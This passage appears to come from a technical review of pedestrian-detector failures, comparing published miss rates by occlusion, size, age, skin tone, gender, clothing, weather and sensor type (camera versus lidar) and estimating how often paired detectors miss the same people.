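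Feifel and colleagues also sorted the occluded people in CityPersons by what hides them. Objects hide 364 people, other pedestrians hide 438, and both hide 130. A tester needs this distinction to separate misses caused by lost information from those caused by NMS. The paper doesn't give each detector's miss rate for these groups, but its evaluation code is public, so a tester could calculate the rates for other detectors.

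### Small and occluded people on unfamiliar roads

Hasan and colleagues compared one-stage and two-stage designs more directly. They used the same backbone, HRNet, for CSP, a one-stage detector without anchors, and for Cascade R-CNN, a two-stage detector. They also tested Cascade R-CNN with a transformer backbone called Swin, which doesn't change its two-stage design.

Each cell in the table gives the log-average miss rate for small people, then for heavily occluded people. Small people are 50 to 75 pixels tall and at least 65% visible, while heavily occluded people are at least 50 pixels tall and 20% to 65% visible. ECP is EuroCity Persons, a set of street images from 31 European cities. The researchers used only its daytime images.

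| Training and test data | Cascade R-CNN, HRNet | CSP, HRNet | Cascade R-CNN, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons, CityPersons | 14.0%, 37.0% | 11.4%, 36.7% | 10.5%, 36.9% |
| CityPersons, ECP | 40.5%, 49.3% | 51.0%, 56.4% | 28.3%, 50.2% |
| ECP, CityPersons | 11.4%, 40.9% | 16.6%, 38.2% | 12.9%, 39.6% |
| ECP, ECP | 12.6%, 33.1% | 50.4%, 57.3% | 9.6%, 25.2% |

Every detector did worse on heavily occluded people than on small ones in every test. The differences between detectors were much less consistent. CSP beat the HRNet version of Cascade R-CNN on small people when both were trained and tested on CityPersons, but was about 10 percentage points worse when the same models were tested on ECP. The detector that is better at finding small people on the dataset it was trained on can therefore be the worse choice elsewhere.

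CSP performed about the same on ECP whether it was trained on ECP or on CityPersons, although training on data from the same dataset as the test images usually helps a lot. Something may have gone wrong in the ECP training run, so the gap of almost 38 points between the two HRNet detectors on small people is weak evidence about their designs.

The transformer backbone, Swin, also did well on images like those it was trained on and less well on very different ones. When trained and tested on ECP, it was better than HRNet on both small and occluded people. But after training on CrowdHuman and testing on Caltech, Swin's log-average miss rate was 37.2% for small people, against 11.2% for HRNet, and 55.1% for heavily occluded people, against 32.3%. Hasan and colleagues suggest that transformers overfit more easily and that researchers had had less time to find good settings for them. These results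 are from 2022, and later transformer backbones may behave differently.

These figures are also no substitute for testing a query-based detector. The older results for DETR and Deformable DETR don't predict how well a current successor with finer feature maps would detect half-hidden people in a street.

### Comparing published figures for heavy occlusion

Published results for occlusion are easy to misread because researchers define "heavily occluded" differently. For heavily occluded people in CityPersons, Hasan and colleagues list a log-average miss rate of 39.4% for CSP, while Feifel and colleagues list 49.3%. The first figure covers people who are 20% to 65% visible, and the second also includes people who are less than 20% visible.

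The list by Feifel and colleagues seems to mix the two definitions. It gives Cascade R-CNN 36.9%, the same result that Hasan and colleagues obtained with the Swin backbone for the narrower group. On the list, Cascade R-CNN therefore appears more than 12 points better than CSP under heavy occlusion, but the gap is 2 or 3 points with the same definition for both.

Even with the same definition, detectors can rank differently on different sets of images. On ECP's validation images, Hasan and colleagues list Faster R-CNN as the worst of three older detectors on heavily occluded people, with 52.0%, compared with 37.0% for YOLOv3 and 42.0% for SSD. On the test images, Faster R-CNN is the best of the three with 38.1%, compared with 40.1% for YOLOv3 and 46.0% for SSD. Faster R-CNN's figure changed by about 14 points, and the other two by 3 or 4. They don't explain the change, which could come from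 a different version of the detector or an error in one of the tables. Anyone who chose a complementary pair of detectors from the validation figures would have relied on a difference that doesn't appear in the test results.

### What these profiles imply for joint misses

None of these studies counted the pedestrians that more than one detector missed. The three detectors that Hasan and colleagues trained and tested on CityPersons had almost the same log-average miss rate for heavily occluded people, but this doesn't show whether they missed the same people.

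Hasan and colleagues show pictures in which Cascade R-CNN finds people whom CSP misses, including small, blurred and badly lit ones, so the two detectors don't always miss the same people. But the researchers picked these scenes to illustrate CSP's failures, so the pictures can't show how often Cascade R-CNN finds someone CSP misses, or how often the reverse happens.

Smajić's results give a rough idea of how much a shared weakness could matter. On the synthetic images, Faster R-CNN missed 11.2% of the people and FCOS missed 12.6%. If their misses were independent, they would both miss 1.4%. Now suppose that a tenth of the people have faint outlines, and that both detectors' miss rates are 50 percentage points higher for them than for everyone else. With only two slices, the covariance between slices is the product of the two slices' shares and the two detectors' gaps:

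0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0225

If the misses are independent within each slice, this weakness alone raises the joint miss rate from 1.4% to about 3.7% and gives a phi of about 0.21.

The designs' different handling of truncation matters far less. Suppose the image border cuts off 2% of the people, and truncation raises the miss rate by 10 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 20 for FCOS. The covariance is then 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.0004, which adds only 0.04 percentage points to the joint miss rate. Even if truncation had no effect on one of the detectors, the pair would share almost as many misses. Differences between designs noticeably reduce joint misses only if they concern attributes that are common and cause many misses.

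These calculations leave out any overlap within slices, which could be larger than the overlap they capture. Smajić had the data to measure it, because the database used to draw the curves stored every detector's result for each annotated pedestrian. Counting the pedestrians missed by both Faster R-CNN and FCOS would have taken little more than a query.

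## Results for age, skin tone, gender and clothing

Most of the evidence on pedestrians' personal characteristics comes from Li and colleagues, who ran eight detectors on the same street images. They first released the study in 2023 as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. The later version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, changed many of the numbers, and one of these changes removed an apparently clear difference between detector designs.

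### Eight detectors on the same people

Four of the eight detectors find many kinds of object: YOLOX and RetinaNet, which are one-stage, and Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which are two-stage. The other four are specific to pedestrians. ALFNet refines its anchors in several steps, CSP has no anchors and detects the centre of each person, and MGAN and PRNet are designed mainly to detect occluded people. None of the eight is a transformer detector.

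The images come from CityPersons, the American driving dataset BDD100K, and EuroCity Persons, whose day and night parts count as separate datasets. Two annotators independently labelled each person's age group and gender, and a third person helped settle disagreements. This produced 20,115 age labels and 16,070 gender labels. Li and colleagues used existing skin-tone labels for 3,513 people in BDD100K.

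The table shows the difference in miss rate between groups, in percentage points. A positive number means the detector missed children more often than adults, dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people, or women more often than men.

| Detector | Age | Skin tone, early version | Skin tone, later version | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 29.8 | 30.7 | −1.4 | 0.7 |
| RetinaNet | 30.1 | 28.0 | −3.9 | 1.9 |
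| Faster R-CNN | 20.9 | −2.4 | −2.6 | 0.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 21.5 | −2.7 | −2.2 | 0.3 |
| ALFNet | 17.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| CSP | 12.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| MGAN | 13.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| PRNet | 16.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.3 |

The age and gender columns use the later version. The age gaps come from a test with a random 80% of the adults. The later version's gaps for skin tone and gender combine the published results for three levels of image contrast, weighted by the number of people at each level, as calculated from the percentages.

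### Every detector misses more children

In the early version, all eight detectors missed a higher proportion of children than of adults on every dataset. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

The gap between miss rates for children and adults varies by detector, and the ranking depends on how the gap is measured. RetinaNet has the largest gap in percentage points, missing children about three times as often as adults (44% against 14%). Cascade R-CNN has a smaller gap in percentage points but misses children five times as often as adults (27% against 5%). CSP has the smallest gap, partly because it already misses 38% of adults. The miss rates differ so much that the detectors were clearly not at matched operating points, so the table can't show which design is best for children.

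Li and colleagues repeated the test with 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults to check whether the imbalance between adults and children could explain the result. The gaps barely changed. This is a weak check, because removing adults at random doesn't make the remaining ones easier or harder to detect, and the number of children, the scarce group, stayed at 591.

It is unclear whether age matters once size is taken into account. In the early version of their paper, Li and colleagues attribute the gap between children and adults to size, since both children and missed pedestrians tend to have smaller boxes. They don't report miss rates for children and adults of the same height in pixels, which would test that explanation.

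Size alone could produce a substantial gap between children and adults. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people below a certain height and 5% of people above it, whatever their age. If 60% of the children and 20% of the adults are below that height, the detector will miss 26% of the children and 12% of the adults. Collecting more images of children might then help less than using a higher-resolution camera. If the gap persisted among people of equal height, the training images would be a more plausible cause.

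### What the age gap does to joint misses

A shared weakness on a small group hardly affects the overall error correlation. Children make up only 3% of the people with age labels. At the later miss rates for YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, if misses are independent within each age group, the shared weakness on children raises the share of people both detectors miss from 0.79% to 0.97% and gives a phi of only 0.02.

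For the children, however, the difference is large. Under the same assumption, both detectors would miss 11% of the children and 0.7% of the adults, making a child about 17 times as likely as an adult to be missed by both. A tester who reported only the overall phi would conclude that age contributes almost nothing to the overlap, so joint miss rates for small groups need to be reported separately.

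Some pairs of detectors have such high published miss rates that they must have missed some of the same pedestrians, whether or not their errors are independent. At night, PRNet missed 93% of the children and ALFNet missed 83%. These add up to 176%, so at least 76% of the children must have been missed by both detectors. The same calculation gives at least 38% for adults. A lower confidence threshold might reduce both figures.

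### The skin-tone gap that disappeared

In the early version, the one-stage detectors YOLOX and RetinaNet each missed 39% of dark-skinned people, compared with 8% and 11% of light-skinned people. The two-stage detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, missed light-skinned people slightly more often than dark-skinned people. Readers could reasonably have concluded that one-stage detectors have a severe weakness on dark skin and that a two-stage detector would compensate.

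That conclusion was doubtful even then, because ALFNet and CSP are also one-stage detectors and their gaps were only 1.4 and 3.4 points. In the later version, YOLOX and RetinaNet no longer have large gaps either. Both miss about 4% of dark-skinned people and a slightly higher share of light-skinned people.

The changes suggest a fault in how the early version ran or scored the general detectors. All four ran in the same software toolkit, and all four have lower miss rates for children in the later version. The four pedestrian-specific detectors ran in other software, and their miss rates for children are identical in both versions. Another sign of a fault is that YOLOX and RetinaNet had exactly the same miss rate for dark-skinned people, 38.78%, or 306 of 789. This could be chance, but an error that affected both detectors seems more likely.

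Three of the later overall gaps, those for RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, are significant by the test that Li and colleagues use. All three detectors miss a larger share of light-skinned people than of dark-skinned people, by 2 to 4 points. The test treats every person as an independent sample, so even these gaps may be less certain than they appear.

The later results therefore don't support the early version's claim that only one-stage detectors have a large skin-tone gap, so that claim isn't a sound basis for choosing a pair of detectors.

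### Finding a person and placing the box

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern's *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) had already pointed to a difference by skin tone, mainly in how well the detectors' boxes fit. They labelled people in BDD100K as having lighter or darker skin, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict how skin reacts to sunlight. They tested Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN with four backbones each.

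When a match required an IoU of 0.75, all eight models had a higher average precision for lighter-skinned people than for darker-skinned people, with means of 67.1% and 55.9%. At an IoU of 0.5, the means were 92.0% and 91.4%, and two models did better on darker-skinned people.

A box of the right size can be off sideways by up to a third of its width at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but only by a seventh at 0.75. Most of the gap that Wilson and colleagues found must therefore come from boxes that met the 0.5 threshold but not the 0.75 one. Such errors may affect a vehicle's estimate of where someone is, but they don't count as misses under the usual 0.5 threshold.

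This fits the later results from Li and colleagues, who also required an IoU of 0.5 and found small gaps. Their skin-tone labels appear to be the ones Wilson and colleagues made for the training images, because the counts of 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people match exactly. The main results of Wilson and colleagues' 2019 study come from a separate set of 487 people.

Wilson and colleagues tested several alternative explanations for the gap:

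- **Occlusion.** Without the occluded people, the gap at an IoU of 0.75 was 12.5 points, slightly larger than the original 11.2.
- **Time of day.** For one Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K, the daytime gap was 5.5 points. At night, the model did better on darker-skinned people, but there were only 15 of them.
- **Weight in training.** The training images contain about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people. Giving darker-skinned people more weight in training improved the results for both groups but left a gap of about 5 points.

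Size could still explain the difference between the groups. The study includes only people whose boxes cover at least 10,000 pixels, because annotators disagreed too often about smaller ones. This excludes distant people from both groups, but the remaining people could still differ between groups in size, clothing, background and posture.

The number of people also limits the result. Wilson and colleagues estimate that their figures for a single model could be off by 17 points for darker-skinned people and 8 points for lighter-skinned people. To confirm a true gap of 5 points, they would need about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. The agreement of eight models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people and trained on the same images. Both designs are also two-stage, so their agreement doesn't show whether other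 families of detectors have the same gap.

### Gender and darkness

Gender has little effect on the overall miss rates. All eight detectors miss women slightly more often than men, but no gap exceeds about 2 percentage points.

The gap between men and women is larger at night. In the early version, no daytime gap exceeded 0.8 points. At night, all eight detectors missed women more often than men, and the difference was significant for six of them. ALFNet, for example, missed about 25% of both men and women by day, but 57% of men and 63% of women at night. If women were missed more only because they are shorter on average, a similar gap should appear by day. Darker clothing or differences in where people were standing could matter more at night, but the labels don't record either.

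Missing labels are another reason for caution. About 4,000 people have an age label but no gender label, because the annotators couldn't identify their gender. If everyone with a gender label also has an age label, ALFNet missed about 58% of the people without a gender label and 32% of those with one. A comparison of men and women therefore leaves out many of the hardest cases, and may leave out more of one gender than the other.

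### Image contrast and rain

The effect of contrast on the age gap differs between detectors. Li and colleagues divided the images into three levels of whole-image contrast.

| Detector | Age gap, highest contrast | Age gap, lowest contrast |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| RetinaNet | 26.6 | 37.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 19.7 | 20.9 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 16.4 | 27.4 |
| ALFNet | 18.4 | 7.8 |
| CSP | 13.2 | 4.0 |
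| MGAN | 4.4 | 9.7 |
| PRNet | 20.1 | 4.1 |

At the lowest contrast, the gap is larger for the general detectors, though only slightly for Faster R-CNN, and much smaller for three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors. This difference may not be reliable enough for a designer to use, because the percentages imply only 76 children at the highest contrast level and 124 at the lowest. YOLOX's gap grows by 9 points with a standard error of about 7, so the increase could easily be chance. The contrast measure also describes the whole image and may not reflect how well a particular child stands out.

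The two groups of detectors differ more clearly in rain. The average miss rate for adults across all eight detectors rises from 18% in dry weather to 29% in rain, and almost all of the rise comes from the pedestrian-specific detectors. Li and colleagues conclude more generally that rain greatly reduces performance.

| Detector | Adults missed, dry | Adults missed, rain |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 10.5% | 9.4% |
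| RetinaNet | 12.5% | 13.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| ALFNet | 25.0% | 45.1% |
| CSP | 26.9% | 48.8% |
| MGAN | 26.5% | 53.0% |
| PRNet | 33.2% | 53.3% |

Rain barely affects some one-stage and some two-stage detectors, so the number of stages doesn't explain the split. Training data might explain it, because a general detector learns from a wider range of pictures than one trained only on street scenes. The two groups also ran in different software, and the rainy and dry images show different streets. A test on the same streets in rain and in dry weather would be more convincing.

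Li and colleagues also suggest that rain may reduce the bias against children, because the age gap is no longer significant for three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors. However, the miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that there were only 20 children. With so few, even a large gap can fail to reach significance. PRNet's gap, for instance, is not significant in rain, although it is slightly larger than in dry weather.

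### Clothing colour and noisy labels

There is less evidence on clothing. Gannamaneni and colleagues used a model called CLIP to label clothing colour, skin colour, age, gender and blur. They then searched for the attributes or pairs of attributes on which each of the three models they tested did worst.

| | Faster R-CNN | SETR | Panoptic-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Draw boxes | Label every pixel | Label every pixel and separate the objects |
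| Test images | BDD100K | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
| Average error | 6% | 1% | 54% |
| Error on the worst slice | 22% | 10% | 100% |
| Recurring attributes | Occlusion, skin colour, clothing colour | Skin colour, clothing colour | Age |
| Correct "young" labels | 69% | 56% | 42% |

Cityscapes, on which CityPersons is based, is a set of street images mostly from German cities. RailSem19 shows scenes from trains and trams. Gannamaneni and colleagues mention occlusion as a recurring attribute for the first two models, but their list of attributes includes it only for BDD100K, so the table also lists it only there.

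Clothing colour is a weakness for both a detector and a model that labels pixels, which is some evidence that it is a common weakness of models that use camera images. Gannamaneni and colleagues say the images are a likely reason that the three models' weaknesses differ, since BDD100K has many night scenes and Cityscapes has many grey ones, while RailSem19 is brighter. If they are right, the three models might have the same weaknesses on the same images.

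The comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the models also differ in task, training data and test images. An industrial partner trained Panoptic-FCN on a large private dataset, and the researchers have no details of the training. For this model, they also used a lower cut-off for what counts as a weak slice, because its average error was so high.

The labels add further uncertainty. On RailSem19, most of the people CLIP labelled as young were adults. The formula for correcting miss rates divides by *p* + *q* − 1, where *p* and *q* are the shares of correct labels in the two groups. For age on RailSem19, this is 0.42 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.39, so the correction makes any measured gap about 2.6 times as large. For example, measured miss rates of 70% for people labelled young and 52% for the others would become about 97% and 51%. The correction enlarges chance differences by the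 same factor, so the estimate of 100% for the worst slice is unreliable.

Skin-colour labels also contain errors. About 82% of the "dark" labels were correct on BDD100K, but only 55% on Cityscapes. Clothing labels were somewhat more accurate, with 65% to 85% correct across the three datasets, but they distinguish only bright from dark clothes and don't identify reflective ones. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimated these shares by checking 60 pictures for each attribute. They excluded people who occupied few pixels, so their results don't describe distant pedestrians.

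### Changing one attribute at a time

Testers can rarely change only a person's clothing in a real image, but they can in a generated one. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) used generated images this way for cars in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*. Their method sets each car's position, angle, type, colour and size, then generates a street around the cars. They made 1,200 scenes with two cars each, and nine images of each scene, to look for errors that persist when other details vary.

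The study includes no pedestrians, but it covers all three detector families. For each image, the researchers take the highest "car" confidence among the boxes that fit a car. They then take the median over the nine images and subtract it from 1, so a higher score means a weaker detector. The table gives the average scores as percentages, at an IoU of 0.5.

| Type of car | Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | YOLOv5x6 (one-stage) | RT-DETR-l (transformer) |
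|---|---|---|---|
| Coupe | 7.3 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| SUV | 10.6 | 31.5 | 15.4 |
| Sedan | 11.3 | 28.5 | 18.4 |
| Smart car | 11.8 | 35.6 | 18.6 |
| Sports car | 14.6 | 36.1 | 19.6 |

The three detectors have difficulty with largely the same types of car. The rank correlation is 0.9 between Faster R-CNN and each of the others, and 0.7 between YOLOv5x6 and RT-DETR-l. These values are rough because there are only five types, but all three detectors do worst on sports cars.

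The three detectors' overall scores are harder to compare. YOLOv5x6 has the best average precision on COCO but the worst score here, which Boreiko and colleagues take as a reason to test weak groups as well as averages. However, the score depends directly on confidence, and the confidence scale differs between detectors.

Detectors with similar profiles can still make different errors in individual scenes. In one scene, a green SUV partly hides a black sports car. Faster R-CNN classifies the sports car as a boat, while YOLOv5x6 classifies it correctly. Changing the sports car's colour alone corrects Faster R-CNN's error, as does hiding less of the car. In another scene, on a snowy street, YOLOv5x6 mistakes a partly hidden sports car for a boat, while RT-DETR-l classifies it correctly. The researchers chose these scenes as illustrations, so the scenes don't show how often the detectors' errors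 coincide. The scenes also differ in image resolution, and the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

Generated images may differ from real ones in ways that affect a detector. To check this, Boreiko and colleagues moved real pictures of cars in front of one another and compared the effect of occlusion with that in their generated images. The average rank correlation was 0.91. They couldn't check colour this way because no set of real images matched their scenes.

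For pedestrians, a similar test could change only the colour of the child's jacket as she steps out between the parked cars, then record which detectors miss her in each version. Repeating this in many scenes would separate the effect of clothing from those of size, occlusion and darkness. It would also show whether changing the jacket makes two detectors both miss the child or only one.

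## Camera and lidar detectors compared

Changing the colour of a child's jacket could affect whether a camera detector finds the child, but a lidar doesn't record colour. It sends infrared laser pulses in many directions and measures how long each echo takes to return, which is about 0.13 microseconds for a person 20 metres away. Each pulse's direction and echo time give the position of one point. The strength of the echo roughly indicates how well the surface reflects infrared light.

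### How a lidar detector finds a pedestrian

A lidar detector usually starts by sorting the points into voxels, which are small boxes in space, or pillars, which are columns as tall as the scene. In *Embracing Single Stride 3D Object Detector with Sparse Transformer*, Fan, Pang and colleagues (2021) use pillars 32 centimetres square and 6 metres tall to cover an area of 150 by 150 metres. A detector of this kind works as follows:

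1. It assigns each point to a pillar and ignores the empty pillars.
2. A small network turns the points in each pillar into a set of features.
3. A larger network combines the features of neighbouring pillars on a map of the ground, seen from above.
4. At each position on the map, the detector predicts three-dimensional boxes with confidence scores.

The last step resembles a one-stage camera detector, and Fan and colleagues took theirs from SSD. Their two-stage version adds a network that processes the points inside each proposed box again.

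An adult half a metre wide covers only two or three pillars in each direction, so a lidar detector can miss people when it shrinks the map. Fan and colleagues tested this with PointPillars, a standard lidar detector, on the Waymo Open Dataset of American street scenes. Average precision for pedestrians rose from 60.9 to 65.1 when the coarsest version of the map had half the original resolution instead of a quarter, while vehicles gained only 2 points. The finer map took about 50% longer to process. Coarse maps therefore make small people harder for both camera and lidar detectors to find, although the sensors measure different things.

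### Points on an adult and a child

The number of lidar points on a person depends on the angle between neighbouring pulses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* takes its examples from Boreas, a dataset recorded with a lidar whose resolution is 0.2° horizontally and 0.1° vertically. At 20 metres, neighbouring points are 7.0 centimetres apart horizontally and 3.5 vertically. An adult 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide gets about 7 columns of 49 points, or about 350 in total. At 60 metres, the gaps are three times as wide in both directions, so the same adult gets a ninth as many points.

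The vehicle's camera has 2,448 pixels across an 81° field of view. With an ordinary lens, a person's height in pixels is about 1,430 times the ratio of their height to their distance. The table compares the two sensors for a child 1.1 metres tall and 30 centimetres wide.

| Person | Lidar points | Visible height in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, 20 m | 350 | 122 pixels |
| Child, 20 m | 135 | 79 pixels |
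| Child, 20 m, lower 40% hidden | 81 | 47 pixels |
| Adult, 60 m | 39 | 41 pixels |
| Child, 60 m | 15 | 26 pixels |
| Child, 60 m, lower 40% hidden | 9 | 16 pixels |

Both sensors lose detail with the square of the distance, and the camera has about 12 pixels for every lidar point at any range. But each lidar point includes a measured distance.

These lidar counts are optimistic because they are calculated as if each person were a solid rectangle and every pulse returned an echo. They are also based on the lidar's finest vertical beam spacing, 0.1°. At that spacing, 128 beams would span less than 13°, but this lidar covers 40°, so the spacing must be wider in places. With evenly spaced beams, each person would get about a third as many points.

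Older lidars have far fewer beams. If a lidar spread 32 beams over the same 40°, they would be 1.35 metres apart vertically at 60 metres. At most one beam could hit the child, and one or two could hit the adult. The lidar in nuScenes, a dataset used in many comparisons of the two sensors, has 32 beams.

### What physics predicts for each attribute

| Attribute | Camera detector | Lidar detector | Shared weakness likely? |
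|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Less light, more noise | Little effect | No |
| Low contrast with the background | Faint outline | Little effect if the background is further away | No |
| Clothing that absorbs infrared | Little effect | Weak or missing echoes | No |
| Distance | Fewer pixels | Fewer points | Yes |
| Small height | Fewer pixels | Fewer points | Yes |
| Occlusion by objects | Less of the body visible | Fewer points on the body | Yes |
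| Crowding | Hidden bodies, boxes lost to NMS | Hidden bodies, merged groups of points | Partly |
| Standing against a pole or wall | Little effect unless the colours are similar | Points merge with those of the object | Mostly lidar |
| Fog | Lower contrast | Weaker echoes, false points | Yes |
| Rain and spray | Drops on the lens, blur | Weaker echoes, false points | Yes |

A label for dark clothing may be of little use in evaluating a lidar, because cameras measure visible light and a fabric that looks black can still reflect infrared well. To learn how clothing affects a lidar, testers should record the strength of the echoes from each person at known distances, as well as the colour of the clothes.

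Mounting the lidar on the roof hardly helps with occlusion. Suppose the lidar is 60 centimetres above the camera, and a child stands half a metre behind a car bonnet, 20 metres ahead. The lidar sees only about 1.5 centimetres more of her than the camera does, because their lines of sight over the bonnet are at nearly the same angle.

Crowding affects the two detectors differently. When one adult stands behind another, their boxes may overlap heavily in the camera image but not on the ground, so NMS on a map seen from above should keep both. The lidar may still get very few points from the person behind. People standing shoulder to shoulder pose a different problem for the lidar detector because their points may fall in neighbouring pillars.

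The early lidar system in *Lidar based Detection and Classification of Pedestrians and Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (2019) often classified tree trunks, signs and telephone poles as pedestrians because their points had similar shapes and volumes. These errors are false alarms, but raising the confidence threshold to remove them can make a detector miss real pedestrians. The system used a few hand-designed measurements of shape, so its error rate is weak evidence of how current detectors perform.

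### Fog reaches both sensors

Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and its echo on the way back. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simple model in which the echo from distance *r* is multiplied by exp(−2*σr*), where *σ* measures the density of the fog. Light reaching the camera passes through the fog only once, so contrast in the image is multiplied by exp(−*σr*). Visibility, the distance at which contrast falls to 2%, is therefore 3.912/*σ*.

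With 200 metres of visibility, *σ* is about 0.02 per metre. A person 60 metres away has 31% of their normal contrast in the camera image, and their lidar echoes have 10% of their normal strength. At 20 metres, contrast is 68% of normal and echo strength is 46%. These percentages don't translate directly into miss rates, because a strong echo can lose 90% of its strength and still be detectable.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that camera and lidar errors will be roughly independent even though fog, heavy rain and snow affect both sensors. On this argument, bad weather makes a camera miss objects, while it makes a lidar detect "ghosts" from particles in the air. The paper assumes this rather than measuring it, and leaves out that fog also reduces a lidar's range and the number of points it returns, so the lidar can miss the same distant pedestrian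 as the camera.

### How many pedestrians both sensors miss

The most direct evidence comes from *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* by Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026). They ran a camera detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar detector, TransFusion-L, on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of 187,544 annotated objects each found.

| | Lidar finds | Lidar misses |
|---|---|---|
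| Camera finds | 28.4% | 13.7% |
| Camera misses | 20.8% | 37.1% |

The camera detector missed 57.9% of pedestrians and the lidar detector missed 50.8%. If their misses were independent, 29.4% of pedestrians would be missed by both, but 37.1% were. The error correlation (phi) is therefore about 0.31, and its highest possible value at these miss rates is 0.87.

A vehicle that reacted to either detector would miss 37.1% of pedestrians, compared with 50.8% for the lidar detector alone. The camera detector found 42% of all pedestrians, but only 27% of those that the lidar detector missed. Adding the camera therefore helps, but much less than it would if the two detectors' misses were independent.

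Phi was higher for cars, at about 0.49, so the two detectors complemented each other better on pedestrians. The camera alone found 13.7% of pedestrians and 5.3% of cars. The pattern was similar in KITTI (11.2% of pedestrians and 3.8% of cars) and Waymo (14.8% and 5.1%). Cao and colleagues don't report joint misses for those two datasets, so the evidence on pedestrians that both detectors miss comes only from nuScenes.

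The high miss rates come partly from the matching rule. Cao and colleagues counted a detection only if its box and the annotated box, seen from above, had an IoU above 0.3. If a pedestrian's box is 70 centimetres square, a box of the same size that is more than 38 centimetres too near or too far fails this test. For a pedestrian 40 metres away, that is a distance error of less than 1%. A camera has to estimate distance from the image, so some of the pedestrians counted as missed were probably detected but put in slightly the wrong place, and a vehicle could still have braked for them.

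Cao and colleagues ran both detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.3 and did not match the detectors' false alarm rates. They varied the thresholds to check that the general patterns held, but didn't report how the joint miss rate changed. The table also lacks confidence intervals, and the same person can appear in many of the 6,019 frames.

A better camera detector reduced the number of pedestrians missed by both the camera and the lidar. Cao and colleagues kept the lidar detector fixed and tried three camera detectors, whose mean average precision ranged from 29.8% to 55.0%. The joint miss rate is the share of pedestrians that the lidar missed minus the share that only the camera found.

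| Camera detector | Found by camera only | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 6.4% | 44.4% |
| BEVFormer | 9.5% | 41.3% |
| StreamPETR | 13.7% | 37.1% |

The choice of camera detector therefore changed the joint miss rate by about 7 percentage points. The detectors differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part of StreamPETR's design was responsible.

### What distance explains

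Cao and colleagues report results by distance only for all types of object together. The values of phi below follow from their percentages.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

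Both detectors get worse with distance, as expected from the point and pixel counts, and their misses become more correlated. A second sensor found two-thirds of the pedestrians the lidar missed close to the vehicle, but only 6% of those it missed beyond 50 metres.

Differences between the four distance bands, however, account for only about a quarter of the overlap. The overall figures imply that the bands contained about 8%, 42%, 29% and 21% of the objects. With these shares, about 0.023 of the covariance is between the bands and 0.076 is within them. The part within the bands could come from occlusion, type of object, or remaining differences in distance. Finding out how much of the overlap for pedestrians has these causes would require the same table for pedestrians alone.

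Pedestrians who were far away and had few lidar points were especially difficult to detect, and both detectors missed them 82% of the time. Cao and colleagues also suggest trusting the camera for pedestrians with fewer than five lidar points, but the confidence of that rule is only 54% to 67%. The rule can't be good advice at long range, where the camera usually misses such pedestrians too.

They also stress that detections by the camera alone peak between 10 and 30 metres. The peak is small, at 11.3% compared with 10.4% for nearer objects. It might reflect a different mix of objects at each distance rather than an advantage for the camera.

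The camera detector's recall (the share of objects it found) was lower than the lidar detector's by 7 percentage points in front of the vehicle and by 20 points behind it. Cao and colleagues think the rear camera's wider lens is a likely cause. A pair of sensors that works well for driving forwards may therefore provide less backup when the vehicle reverses.

Other studies agree that the sensors overlap most at short range. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that the objects with high redundancy between camera and lidar were very close to the vehicle. It recommends removing some nearby lidar points to save computation, since this hardly affected detection. But if a vehicle must be able to rely on either sensor alone, removing those points would discard backup data where it is most useful.

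*VaLID* (2024) reports that camera detectors found some objects on KITTI that the lidar detector PV-RCNN missed, although the camera detectors performed worse overall. The lidar methods also produced many false alarms, some with high confidence. The camera detectors' false alarms were distributed differently, so one sensor could help check the other. However, requiring both sensors to agree would miss every pedestrian that only one of them detected.

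None of these comparisons reports pedestrian recall separately by occlusion, darkness or weather. Cao and colleagues leave out light and weather because datasets record them for a whole scene, and a scene label can't explain why a camera detects one pedestrian and misses another in the same rainy scene. A tester could still compare the joint miss rate in night scenes with the rate in daytime scenes.

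Lidar results comparable to the camera results are also hard to find for children and clothing. Li and colleagues found that all eight of their camera detectors missed children more often than adults. Based on the point counts, lidar detectors should have the same weakness. The full nuScenes labels distinguish children from adults, so a tester could use them to check this and count the children that both sensors miss.

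### The IIHS test of reflective clothing

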